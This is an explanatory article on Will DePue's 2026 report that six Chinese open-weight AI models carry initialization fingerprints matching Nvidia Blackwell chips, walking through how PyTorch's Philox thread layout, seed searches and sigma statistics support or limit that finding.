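# The six Chinese AI models that Will DePue's November 2026 report linked to Nvidia Blackwell chips

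## What did DePue report about the six models?

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported that six Chinese AI models contain numerical patterns matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which sellers may export to China only with a US licence. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group released the six models between April and November 2026. Earlier models from the same four companies match Hopper, the Nvidia generation before Blackwell.

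DePue published the findings in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a report from Unemployment Labs. The news site TechCrunch describes Unemployment Labs as a nonprofit that DePue leads, according to Owen (2026) in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*.

All six are open-weight models, meaning the companies put the models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns input into output, online for anyone to download. DePue worked from those files alone, without leaked documents or insiders. Similar accusations predated his report. In December 2025 the news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that smugglers had brought Blackwell chips into China and that DeepSeek was using them (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025). In February 2026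 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell, but did not disclose how the government knew (Jones, *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim*, 2026). By July the US government was also alleging that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign ones (Ferreira, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, 2026). Unlike these accusers, DePue published technical evidence. Outsiders can check part of it because he also released scripts and sample weights for five models, one of them the older DeepSeek-V3.

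The table gives the result for each model. "SMs" are streaming multiprocessors, the processing units of an Nvidia chip, and their number distinguishes one class of chip from another.

| Company | Model | Released | SMs | Matching chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
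| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 |

Perhaps only five of the six models were trained from scratch. Kimi K3.1-Pro and Kimi K3 share the same seed, the number from which the software generates all of a model's starting values, and DePue thinks K3.1-Pro may be K3 with more post-training (further training of an already trained model, for example to follow instructions).

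The change from Hopper to Blackwell appears at a different point in each company's releases. DeepSeek's last model to match Hopper is DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024. The change falls between Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) and Kimi K3 at Moonshot, between M2.7 (April) and M3 at MiniMax, and between Ling-3.0-flash (August) and Ling-3.1-flash at Ant Group. Moonshot built Kimi K2.7-Code, posted six weeks before K3, on its Hopper-era weights, but a small part of the model matches Blackwell's B200 or B300.

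These are release dates, and a company initializes a model before training it. DePue assumes that most of the six took two to three months to train. If that is right for Ling-3.1-flash, Ant Group started the model in August at the latest, at about the time it was releasing a model with a Hopper match. The release order therefore gives only a rough date for when each company first had Blackwell chips, and some companies may well have used Hopper and Blackwell chips at the same time.

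The newest models that DePue could read from their competitors Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all still match Hopper. DePue found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan. This is consistent with Meituan's statement that it trained the model on another kind of specialised AI chip.

### Weights, seeds and threads

Training gives a model's weights their useful values. The software feeds the model a long stream of text, compares its predictions with what actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, over and over. The weights need starting values before they can be adjusted, so the software first assigns a value to each one, a step called initialization. Engineers want these values to be random because parts of the model that started out identical would receive identical adjustments and never learn to do different things.

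Computers usually do this with a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure whose output looks random but is determined entirely by the seed. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, runs a generator called Philox on graphics chips. With the same seed and settings, Philox produces the same numbers every time, so engineers can repeat an experiment from the same starting point. But the same seed may not give identical results across different platforms or software versions, or between an ordinary processor and a graphics chip, according to PyTorch's documentation, which Jones cites.

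One of the things that can differ is how the chip divides the work. A graphics chip fills billions of weights quickly because it splits the job among a great many threads, small streams of work that run in parallel. Each thread runs on one of the chip's SMs. In a large enough initialization PyTorch uses 2,048 threads for every SM, so the SM count fixes the thread count:

- 132 SMs (Hopper): 270,336 threads
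- 148 SMs (Blackwell B200 and B300): 303,104 threads
- 152 SMs (Blackwell GB200 and GB300): 311,296 threads

Owen illustrates the consequence with a team of writers filling a row of empty boxes. The seed determines each writer's list of numbers, and the writers take turns filling boxes from their lists. The first of 48 writers fills boxes 1, 49, 97 and so on, while the first of 40 fills boxes 1, 41, 81 and so on. Each writer's list stays the same, but after the first 40 boxes the numbers land in different places. In DePue's simplified version, only 6 percent of the values stay where they were when the number of writers changes.

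In this analogy, the writers are the threads and the boxes are the weights. A Hopper chip and a Blackwell chip that start from the same seed generate the same sequences but arrange them differently across the model, in what is called the thread layout. If a pattern in a finished model's weights matches one thread layout, DePue calls it a fingerprint, and it points to the class of chip with the matching number of SMs.

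Training changes a model's weights unevenly. Some weights, such as those a company reserves for symbols that never appear in training, keep their starting values almost exactly, and many others retain a faint statistical trace of them. DePue used this evidence to work out a seed and a thread count by searching through about 6 trillion combinations.

### Why each match gives a pair of chips

Nvidia sells each generation as several products, and products with the same number of SMs leave the same fingerprint. In the Hopper generation, the H100 SXM, H200 and H800 all have 132 SMs. The H200 has more memory than the H100, and the H800 is a variant for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. SXM is the module format for large servers, and the plug-in card version of the H100 has fewer SMs.

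Among the Blackwell chips, the B300 is a later version of the B200 with more memory, and both show up as 148 SMs. The GB200 and GB300 combine Blackwell graphics chips with Grace, an Nvidia CPU, and their graphics chips show up as 152 SMs. The thread layout therefore can't distinguish a B200 from a B300 when the match is at 148, or a GB200 from a GB300 when it is at 152.

This ambiguity matters little for the Blackwell models, because all four products need a US licence for export to China. It matters more for the older models, because a Hopper match cannot show which Hopper chip a company used. Owen, citing TechCrunch's coverage, notes that the United States allows exports of the H200 to China on certain conditions, including a 25 percent tariff. Other Hopper chips have faced different rules at different times. DePue lists the H800 for DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 based on the companies'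 own disclosures.

### Created on, trained on, illegally obtained

Someone who reads that a Chinese model "used Blackwell" could take it to mean any of three things:

1. A Blackwell chip created the model's starting weights.
2. Blackwell chips trained the model.
3. The company obtained the chips illegally.

DePue asserts the first, infers the second and does not assert the third.

The fingerprint is direct evidence only for the first. DePue has backed it with tests on physical Blackwell chips for two of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. He knows of one other possible explanation, an AMD chip in an unusual configuration, which he has ruled out for V4-Flash and considers very unlikely for the other five. According to *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, no independent team had confirmed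 all the findings by 16 November.

Concluding that a model was trained on Blackwell chips because it was initialized on one requires assuming that the company used the same kind of chip for both. That assumption is natural, but a company could initialize a model on a Blackwell machine and train it on different hardware. Initialization is a brief job at the start, whereas training at this scale occupies hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months. DePue writes that the fingerprint "supports, without proving" the inference that the model was trained on Blackwell chips.

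A company could also initialize a model on Hopper chips and then train it on Blackwell, and the weights would still match Hopper. So the Hopper matches at Alibaba, Tencent and the others do not show that those companies lack Blackwell chips.

DePue states that the findings do not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone breached export controls. The numbers in a model do not show where a chip was or who owned it, and Chinese companies can rent Blackwell systems in data centres abroad.

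DePue has not always been this cautious. The report's first main finding is that the six models "read as Blackwell-trained", which belongs to the second claim. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) reproduces a post on X in which DePue announced "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had "built their newest models on" Blackwell chips. "Built" can mean created, trained or both, and most readers will probably take it to mean "trained". The body of the Unemployment Labs report is worded more carefully and is the better guide to what the evidence supports.

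Much of the press went further than DePue did. A Tom's Hardware headline from 14 November reads "Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using banned Nvidia ...". This makes the inference about training the main allegation. The word "banned" also suggests that the companies had no right to use the chips, which would not follow even if the training claim were certain.

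A day earlier, Barmann (2026) had made the same leap in *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips*, whose headline continues "China Wasn't Supposed to Have". Barmann quotes DePue's caveat about training, but a few lines later raises the possibility that an intermediary company gained illegal access to Blackwell chips, on which DePue reports no finding. Barmann also misreads the 2026 change as a move to Nvidia, writing that the four companies only began training on its chips between April and October 2026. Hopper chips are also Nvidia chips, and the change was to a newer generation.

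### Changes after publication

When Owen retrieved the report on 14 November, two days after publication, its title had changed to "Chinese frontier AI models carry the fingerprint of export-controlled GPUs", dropping the words "Top" and "NVIDIA Blackwell".

Some of the estimates also changed. In the version of 12 November, DePue estimated that training Kimi K3 took 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips and training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500. Four days later, Antipov gave DePue's estimates as about 4,500 and about 3,000, with a total of about 12,000 chips for five training runs and a range of 7,000 to 22,000. The best estimates in the first version add up to between 6,600 and 9,250.

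The identification of the chips depends on the thread counts, which did not change in those first days. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints*, from 13 November, gives the same three numbers that Owen took from the later text.

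## How can published weights show which chip created them?

DePue identifies each model's chip from the number of parallel threads that filled in the model's starting values. The companies' published files do not list this number, so he infers it from the weights. He calls this procedure checkpoint forensics, after the term for a saved copy of a model's weights, a checkpoint. It can work only if chips with different numbers of SMs arrange the starting values differently, and if enough of that arrangement survives months of training for a search to find it.

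### How the thread count moves the numbers

PyTorch stores a model's weights in tensors, which are large tables of numbers, and initializes one tensor at a time. On an Nvidia chip, it uses the random number generator Philox through Nvidia's cuRAND library, as Emergent explains. Philox gives each thread its own sequence, which depends only on the seed and the thread's number. With the same seed, thread 5 therefore gets the same sequence on a Hopper chip as on a Blackwell chip.

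In a simple version of the process, the threads fill the tensor in passes, and each thread writes one value per pass. In the first pass, thread 0 fills position 0, thread 1 fills position 1, and so on through the last thread. In the second pass, thread 0 fills the next empty position with the second number of its sequence.

Dividing a number's position by the thread count shows where the number came from, with positions and threads both counted from zero. The remainder is the thread, and the whole part of the result is the number of passes already completed. The table applies this to four positions.

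| Position | 132 SMs (270,336 threads) | 148 SMs (303,104 threads) | 152 SMs (311,296 threads) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 | thread 200,000, pass 1 | thread 200,000, pass 1 | thread 200,000, pass 1 |
| 300,000 | thread 29,664, pass 2 | thread 300,000, pass 1 | thread 300,000, pass 1 |
| 305,000 | thread 34,664, pass 2 | thread 1,896, pass 2 | thread 305,000, pass 1 |
| 1,000,000 | thread 188,992, pass 4 | thread 90,688, pass 4 | thread 66,112, pass 4 |

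The value at position 200,000 is the same on all three chips, because each has more than 200,000 threads and reaches that position in the first pass. A Hopper chip runs out of threads before position 300,000 and starts again from thread 0, so thread 29,664 writes the second number of its sequence there. Both Blackwell layouts still have threads left, so thread 300,000 writes its first number there. The value at position 300,000 therefore distinguishes Hopper from Blackwell, but not a B200 from a GB200.

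The two Blackwell layouts use different threads to fill position 305,000. A chip with 148 SMs is on its second pass by that position and fills it with thread 1,896. A chip with 152 SMs is still on its first pass, with about 6,000 threads left, and fills it with thread 305,000.

Once the smaller chip has finished its first pass, the two arrangements never agree again, except by coincidence. In a tensor of a billion weights, a Hopper chip and a Blackwell chip agree on the first 270,336 values, or about 0.03 percent. (The 6 percent in DePue's version of the writers example comes from a much shorter row of boxes.)

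The correct seed with the wrong thread count produces mostly the right numbers, but in the wrong positions. Emergent describes only the change in positions, but some numbers also differ because a chip with more threads uses more sequences and takes fewer numbers from each. To fill a billion weights, a Hopper chip takes about 3,700 numbers from each of its 270,336 sequences, while a 148-SM chip takes about 3,300 from each of its 303,104. About 11 percent of the numbers in each version do not appear in the other.

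Programmers had already run into differences like these. In *Dropout*, a discussion on PyTorch's forum, a user reported running the same code with the same seed on two Nvidia gaming cards. The code was meant to set a random half of one million values to zero, and the result was 998,874 on a GTX 1070 and 998,836 on a GTX 1080 Ti. The 1070 has 15 SMs and the 1080 Ti has 28, which would explain the difference.

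Two graphics chips given the same seed begin to produce different numbers only when a tensor has more positions than the smaller chip has threads. A reply in another forum discussion, *Manual Seed Non-deterministic on Different GPUs*, seems to contradict this, saying that the same seed should give the same numbers on different chips as long as the software versions match. But the example there generates only one number, which is always the first in thread 0's sequence.

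### Checking the example against PyTorch's code

PyTorch's published source code contains the rule for the thread count, so anyone can check it without relying on DePue. Debian's copy of one source file, *rng_prims.py*, shows the calculation. PyTorch groups threads into blocks of 256. It reads the chip's maximum number of threads per SM and divides that by 256 to get the number of blocks each SM can hold. The maximum is 2,048 on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre chips, so each SM holds eight blocks.

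PyTorch then starts enough blocks to give every value in the tensor its own thread, up to a limit of eight blocks per SM. A chip with 132 SMs reaches the limit at 1,056 blocks of 256 threads, or 270,336 threads in total. The same calculation gives exactly DePue's figures for 148 and 152 SMs.

Because of this limit, the rule applies only to large initializations. A tensor with fewer than 270,336 values doesn't reach the limit on any of these chips, so every value gets its own thread and the three layouts are identical.

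The chip, not PyTorch, sets the figure of 2,048 threads per SM. Nvidia's recent gaming cards, including Blackwell ones, allow 1,536. Neither 303,104 nor 311,296 is a multiple of 1,536, so these cards cannot produce either of the layouts DePue found in the six models.

The worked example simplifies the process by having each thread draw one number per pass. A real thread draws four at a time, but the table stays the same because PyTorch spaces the four numbers apart by the total number of threads, which is where four single passes would have put them.

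A more important omission is that a model has many tensors, and Philox doesn't start over for each one. After filling a tensor, PyTorch moves the starting point in every thread's sequence forward so that the next tensor gets fresh numbers. According to comments in the C++ version of the code on the package host Gemfury, this step must be at least as large as the count of numbers a thread has just used. Each thread uses fewer numbers on a larger chip, so the step also depends on the number of SMs.

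By PyTorch's formula, if the first tensor has a billion weights, the second starts 3,700 numbers into each sequence on a Hopper chip, 3,300 on a chip with 148 SMs, and 3,216 on one with 152. So even a tensor too small to reach the thread limit can differ between chips if a large tensor came before it.

Large models also do not fit on one chip, so a company splits the model among many. Each chip may initialize only its own piece, counting positions from zero again and perhaps using its own seed. The software version can matter too.

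Even with these complications, the arrangement of the values still depends on the number of SMs, but anyone reconstructing a model's starting values has more to guess. If they guessed wrong about how the company split the model or the order in which it filled the tensors, the search would fail even with the right seed and thread count. A failed search is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one.

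### What survives training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words and pieces of words, and has a table with one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts a token's row when the token appears in the text. The best-preserved weights are in the rows of tokens that never appear, because nothing in the text causes training to change them.

Even these rows do not always match their starting values exactly, because many companies shrink every weight by a tiny fraction at each training step to keep the weights from growing too large. Shrinking a row preserves the pattern among its numbers, so it makes sense to compare rows by correlation, which is 1 when two patterns match perfectly and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

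These rows are the most direct evidence. DePue compared those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 one by one with values he generated on physical Blackwell chips.

An untouched row can reveal the seed wherever it is in the token table, but it can reveal the chip only if it is far enough down. If the table is the first tensor that a chip fills and each row has 7,000 weights, the first 38 rows lie entirely below position 270,336 and are the same on all three layouts.

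Elsewhere in the model, the trace is a "weak but measurable relationship" to the starting values, according to DePue, whom Owen quotes. It remains because training adds adjustments to the starting values instead of replacing them. If the adjustments add up to about 100 times the size of the starting values and are unrelated to them, the finished weights still have a correlation of about 0.01 with the starting values. Nobody could detect this in a single weight, but over millions of weights the unrelated adjustments average out and the small common part remains.

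Other researchers have also found lasting traces of initialization. *SeedPrints*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes using these traces to identify models. It reports that existing fingerprinting methods are unreliable during pretraining, the long main stage of training, because they depend on features that emerge only after a lot of training, whereas the traces of initialization are present from the start and persist. The method is meant to show which model descends from which, so it does not confirm DePue's conclusions about any chip, but it makes it more plausible that a seed leaves a recognisable mark on a model that has been through full-scale training.

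### Searching for the seed and the layout

DePue did not know the seed or the thread count for any of the six models, so he tried possible values for both. For each combination, he could calculate the numbers expected at certain positions and compare them with the published weights. He took the combination that best reproduced the surviving pattern as the candidate for that model.

Philox suits this kind of search because anyone who knows the seed, the thread and the place in the sequence can calculate a number directly, without generating the ones before it. Testing a combination therefore takes one calculation per weight compared, rather than recreating the whole model.

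PyTorch accepts about 18 billion billion different seeds. Even if all 6 trillion of DePue's combinations had used the same layout, they would have covered less than a millionth of those seeds.

DePue's search would almost certainly miss a seed picked at random from the full range, so it depends on companies choosing seeds from a much smaller range. Engineers often do, because a seed has to be fixed but not secret. The example in *Reproducibility*, a page in PyTorch's official documentation, uses 0, and the code in the two forum discussions uses 0 and 1.

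A search this large will always find some combination that looks better than the rest, even in weights that contain no trace. DePue therefore kept some of the weights out of the search. After choosing the best combination, he tested it unchanged on those weights, as Owen describes. A combination that had matched only by luck would be unlikely to match them too.

The held-out test guards against a chance match, but it can't detect a mistake that affects the whole model, because the held-out weights come from the same file and the same initialization as the rest. For example, if another device produced the same layout as a B200, both sets of weights would match equally well.

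### What 20 sigma means

DePue reports the strength of each match in sigma, which measures how far a result is above what random variation would produce. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times, the number of heads will be within 50 of 5,000 about two thirds of the time, and one sigma here is 50 heads. A result of 5,100 heads is 2 sigma above the average, and about one person in 44 would get at least that many.

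An extreme result is less surprising when many people try. If 6 trillion people each tossed a fair coin 10,000 times, the luckiest would get about 5,365 heads, which is 7.3 sigma. DePue's search makes 6 trillion attempts and keeps the best, so its top score can also be high by chance.

Unemployment Labs estimates that the strongest match chance would produce in the search is about 8 sigma. If the random variation follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected maximum is a little over 7 sigma, and a search of this size would reach 8 sigma by luck less than once in a hundred attempts. The 8 sigma estimate is therefore slightly cautious.

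The matches for the six models are far above this. The strongest evidence for each model ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test that DePue reports reaches 20 sigma. If the variation is normally distributed, the chance that a search of 6 trillion combinations would produce even one 20-sigma match by luck is less than one in 10^75.

For a given correlation, sigma grows with the square root of the number of weights compared. A correlation of 0.01 over 4 million weights gives 20 sigma, while a perfect match over only 2,500 weights gives 50. A model at 1,385 sigma is therefore not 28 times as certain as one at 49, and the wide range among the six models may have more to do with how many usable weights each one had than with how sure the identification is.

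These figures also depend on how DePue estimated the random variation. If weights vary together in ways that the estimate ignores, the true sigma values are lower than reported. The variation would have to be two and a half times as large as DePue assumes to bring the weakest test down to the 8 sigma that chance could produce, and about six times as large for the model whose best evidence is 49 sigma. An error of that size is possible in principle, but it should also have produced false matches on the held-out weights and on models whose hardware is known.

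A high sigma rules out chance, but not a wrong assumption. Getting 6,000 heads in 10,000 coin tosses is a 20-sigma result, which proves that the tosses were not fair but does not show whether the coin is bent or the person tossing it is cheating. Similarly, a strong match at 303,104 threads shows that something with 303,104 threads filled in the weights. Concluding that it was a B200 or B300 requires assuming that nothing else the company could have used has the same layout. A higher sigma would not exclude the AMD alternative, because that chip would match just as strongly.

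### Models with known hardware

One way to look for wrong assumptions in the method is to test it on models whose hardware is already known. DePue found 24 models whose developers had publicly stated what hardware they used, and his reading matched the developer's statement in every case. Such models are not easy to find. In *ai hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, Hugging Face, which runs the main website for open-weight models, found no recoverable indication of the hardware used for more than 40 percent of the models it analyzed.

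A perfect score on 24 models is good evidence that the method usually works, but it does not show that errors are rare. A method that is wrong one time in ten would still get all 24 right about 8 percent of the time. A correct result also means only that the method identified the class of chip, not the exact product.

For the six Chinese models, the most important number is how many of the 24 developers had used Blackwell, but DePue does not break the total down by chip in his main findings. If nearly all of the 24 had used Hopper, a method that returned Hopper every time would have done almost as well.

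Nemotron-3 Ultra, developed by Nvidia, is the only model named in DePue's main findings that has disclosed Blackwell hardware. According to its technical report, one phase of training used the GB200, and its weights match 152 SMs, as Kimi K3's do. This is a useful test of DePue's method, which would predict either the GB200 or one other chip from a 152-SM match. But it is only one model, and the disclosure covers only part of its training.

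DePue names no comparable case for the 148-SM layout in those findings, and the evidence for it comes from hardware tests instead. Antipov reports that DePue ran his tests on an H100, a B300 and a GB200, and that the B300 reproduced starting values from DeepSeek-V4-Flash that the H100 could not. Together with PyTorch's source code, this result leaves little doubt that a B300 produces the layout with 303,104 threads. More Blackwell models with known hardware would mainly help show how reliably the search recovers that layout from trained weights.

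Developers who disclose their hardware normally mean the chips they used for training, whereas DePue's method identifies the chips they used for initialization. If the two match for all 24 models, companies seem to usually initialize and train a model on the same class of chip. This makes it more reasonable to infer the training chip from the initialization chip, at least for companies that behave like those that disclose their hardware.

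### The Chinese models that still match Hopper

The method might also report Blackwell for any recent Chinese model, perhaps because of a change in the software Chinese companies use. The Hopper matches at Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun are evidence against this. Unlike the 24 disclosed cases, these matches have not been confirmed as correct, but they show that the method gives different results for different recent models.

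The older Hopper models from the four companies with Blackwell matches are a closer comparison, because each company probably reused much of its software for the next model. Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash and Ling-3.1-flash came out only two months apart. If a quirk in Ant Group's software had caused a false Blackwell match in Ling-3.1-flash, one might expect the same in Ling-3.0-flash. Ant Group could have changed its software between the two, so this is not conclusive, but a change of chips is the simpler explanation.

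DePue refers to "the newest models we could read", so a company may have newer models on which the method failed. It might fail for several ordinary reasons. The company may have chosen a seed outside the search range or used software other than PyTorch. It may also have generated the starting values on an ordinary processor and then copied them to the graphics chips, which leaves no trace of a graphics chip's thread layout in the weights. Programmers sometimes do this on purpose to get the same values on every machine.

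The lack of an Nvidia fingerprint in LongCat-2.0 proves little about which chips trained it. It fits Meituan's statement that it trained the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large groups of chips designed specifically for AI. It would also fit a model that Meituan had initialized on an ordinary processor and then trained on Nvidia chips. Antipov likewise writes that the absence of a fingerprint does not by itself show what hardware a company used later. Meituan's statement is therefore better evidence about LongCat-2.0's training hardware than DePue's result.

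### Can others repeat the analysis?

DePue's scripts and sample weights are on GitHub, in the repository macrogrants/checkpoint-forensics. Anyone can use them to check whether a seed and thread count he reports reproduce the sample values. This doesn't require a Blackwell chip. Philox is a fixed procedure, so an ordinary computer can calculate the number at each position for any thread count, apart from small rounding differences.

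One of the five sample models is DeepSeek-V3, which is not among the six with Blackwell matches, so the samples include at most four of those six. They also do not let an outsider repeat the whole investigation. Anyone who reruns the scripts on the samples must trust that DePue copied the weights correctly and chose them fairly. A more thorough researcher could start from the companies' complete files, which are public.

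Emergent described the findings as "independently verifiable" on 13 November, the day after publication. That is fair for much of the evidence, but it does not mean that anyone had verified it. Three days later, Antipov said that nobody had yet confirmed all the findings, which leaves open whether someone had already repeated some of them.

Rerunning DePue's scripts would reveal a copying error or a false report of the results, but it would repeat any mistake in the code. Another team could test the results more rigorously by writing its own program from PyTorch's source code, running it on the companies' original files, and checking whether it finds the same seeds and thread counts.

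## What was found in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro?

DeepSeek released both models on 24 April 2026, according to *Inference Dashboard / Model*, a page from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. DePue matched the smaller V4-Flash to a chip with 148 SMs and the larger V4-Pro to a chip with 152. He then reproduced hundreds of rows of Flash's starting weights on a physical Blackwell chip. Unemployment Labs reports no such test for Pro, so the evidence is stronger for Flash.

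The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the sizes of both models. They are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The active parameters, the weights used for any one token, are therefore a small part of the total.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
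| Active parameters | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Weights in each row of the token table | 4,096 | 7,168 |
| Matching layout | 148 SMs (B200 or B300) | 152 SMs (GB200 or GB300) |
| Test on physical chips | B300 and H100 | No report of one |

DeepSeek's model card gives Flash's total as 285 billion, presumably because of rounding.

### What DeepSeek has disclosed about its hardware

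DeepSeek named the H800 as the chip it used for V3. The V4 technical report's chapters on infrastructure and pre-training describe the training software in detail but do not name the chips. The omission proves little, since many developers leave this information out.

DeepSeek's report on V4 suggests that the company trained it on Nvidia chips. The report refers to "our GPU cluster" and explains how DeepSeek gave each streaming multiprocessor (SM) its own memory buffer during the backward pass, the training step that calculates how to adjust the weights. SM is Nvidia's term, but both Hopper and Blackwell chips have SMs, so this does not show which generation DeepSeek used.

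Two other details support assumptions behind DePue's method. DeepSeek's training software uses components of PyTorch, and DePue's search works only if PyTorch's generator produced the starting values. DeepSeek also wanted its training to be bit-for-bit repeatable so that engineers could trace faults more easily. Engineers normally fix the seed for this purpose, which makes it more likely that a search can find it.

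V4's use of FP4, a four-bit number format, also suits Blackwell but is weak evidence about the training hardware. Part of the model calculates in FP4, which Blackwell chips can multiply directly and Hopper chips cannot. DeepSeek also says that on "existing hardware" multiplying FP4 numbers by FP8 (eight-bit) numbers is no faster than multiplying FP8 by FP8, which is true of Blackwell. However, DeepSeek could have learned this from Nvidia's public documentation, and it may have been thinking of the chips people would run the model on. During training, it converted the experts' FP4 weights back to FP8 for the calculations, which Hopper chips can also handle.

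DeepSeek's work with Huawei mostly concerns inference, which means running a finished model for users. In the technical report, DeepSeek describes a way for chips to exchange data while they calculate, and says it tested this on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. The method made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and up to 1.96 times as fast in tasks where delays matter most, such as generating the trial answers that a model learns from in post-training. DeepSeek published the Nvidia version of the code. None of this shows that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend chips, although it could have used them for some of the work.

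DeepSeek also gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, access to V4 several weeks before its release, according to *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, a DeepLearning.AI article that summarises reporting by Reuters. Chip makers use early access to make sure a new model runs efficiently on their chips. The US official's claim that DeepSeek trained on Blackwell could still be true, because a company can train a model on one maker's chips and prepare it to run on another's.

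### The test of V4-Flash on a B300 and an H100

DePue selected 469 rows of Flash's weights that seemed to have kept their starting values, and tried to generate the same rows with standard PyTorch on real chips. Antipov reports that a B300 reproduced 461 of the rows with a correlation above 0.99, including 445 that matched bit for bit, and that an H100 did not reproduce them.

The H100 result shows that the chip makes a difference, and the expected difference is easy to calculate for Flash's token table. Each SM runs 2,048 threads, so two SMs fill exactly one row of 4,096 weights. A B300 fills 74 rows in each pass and an H100 fills 66. If a single chip fills the table from the top, both chips produce the same first 66 rows. The H100 then starts its second pass at row 67, and the B300 at row 75.

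An H100 therefore puts the numbers from a B300's row 75 in row 67. With the right seed, an H100 would generate most of Flash's starting rows but assign them to the wrong tokens, so no row after the 66th would match in a direct comparison. The token table has about 128,000 rows, and unused tokens are usually near the end.

### What a bit-for-bit match adds

Two rows can correlate highly even if one is scaled down or has small errors. A bit-for-bit match requires every number in the published row to equal the number from the B300, down to the last binary digit in the file.

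A correlation close to 1 across a single row of 4,096 numbers already gives about 64 sigma, which is enough to rule out chance. An exact match also shows that training left the row unchanged, or changed it too little to affect the stored digits. DePue can therefore examine the original values directly, without having to separate a faint trace from the effects of training.

It also shows that DePue repeated the original calculation in nearly every detail. A chip typically turns the generator's raw output into starting values by calculating logarithms, sines and cosines, multiplying the result by a spread the engineers chose, and rounding it. A different formula, spread or rounding rule would probably change the last digits of at least some numbers in each row. DePue used such small differences to rule out an AMD chip for Flash.

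The match does not show whether DeepSeek used a B200 or a B300. DePue ran his test on a B300, but a B200 has the same number of SMs and should give the same digits. These rows also cannot show which chips trained the model, because training did not change them.

DeepSeek reports that it used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, for the token table. This is hard to reconcile with 445 exact rows. With the settings in *DeepSeek-V4*, each step would shrink a weight by up to 0.0027 percent, and after more than 400,000 steps an unused row would be less than a ten-thousandth of its original size. It would still have a correlation near 1 with its starting values, but it would not match them bit for bit.

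DeepSeek's software most likely does not apply the decay to rows that receive no other adjustment, or exempts the whole table. DePue might have reversed the decay before comparing the rows, but recovering every digit after so many rounded multiplications would be difficult. The apparent conflict does not cast much doubt on the test. If the rows have the width of Flash's token table, 445 of them contain about 1.8 million numbers, and the B300 is unlikely to have reproduced all of those exactly with the wrong seed or layout.

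### The rows that did not match exactly

Of the remaining 24 rows, 16 have a correlation above 0.99 but are not exact, and eight are below 0.99. A wrong seed or thread count can't be the reason, because it would have spoiled nearly all the rows. The tokens for these 24 rows may have appeared in the training text after all, perhaps only once or twice.

DeepSeek's published settings make it possible to estimate how much a single appearance of a token changes its row in the token table. DeepSeek trained the table with AdamW, a method whose adjustments depend mainly on the learning rate, which engineers set, and very little on the size of the error. If a token appears once during the main part of training, AdamW moves each number in its row by about 0.0016 in total over the following steps. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3's starting values had a standard deviation of 0.006, and DeepSeek writes that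 V4 follows V3 in details the V4 report leaves out.

If Flash used the same spread, a single appearance would lower the row's correlation to about 0.97, below DePue's threshold of 0.99. Near the end of training, when the learning rate was ten times lower, an appearance would change some of the digits but leave the correlation above 0.999. So stray appearances could explain both the eight rows and the sixteen.

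Post-training is another possible cause. DeepSeek added special tokens to V4 for tasks such as calling a tool, deciding whether to search the web, and writing a title for a conversation. If these tokens never appeared in the pre-training text, their rows would have kept their starting values until post-training changed them. Both explanations are conjecture, but checking which tokens the 24 rows belong to could test them.

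The eight rows probably come close to matching. A perfect match over 469 rows of 4,096 numbers would give 1,386 sigma, and the highest figure DePue reports for any of the six models is 1,385. If that figure comes from this test, the eight rows must still correlate strongly with the B300's values, because eight unrelated rows would lower the total to about 1,362. The figure's link to Flash is only a guess, based on how close 1,385 is to 1,386.

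### The evidence for V4-Pro

For Pro, DePue relies on the match his search found and on the test with held-out weights. His main findings don't give a separate sigma value for Pro, but the range for all six models starts at 49. Pro's strongest evidence is therefore at least 49 sigma, which makes chance an unrealistic explanation for its match too.

Pro lacks the exact comparison with a physical chip that makes the case for Flash strong. Owen also reports that the AMD comparison, which settled the question for Flash, was inconclusive for Pro.

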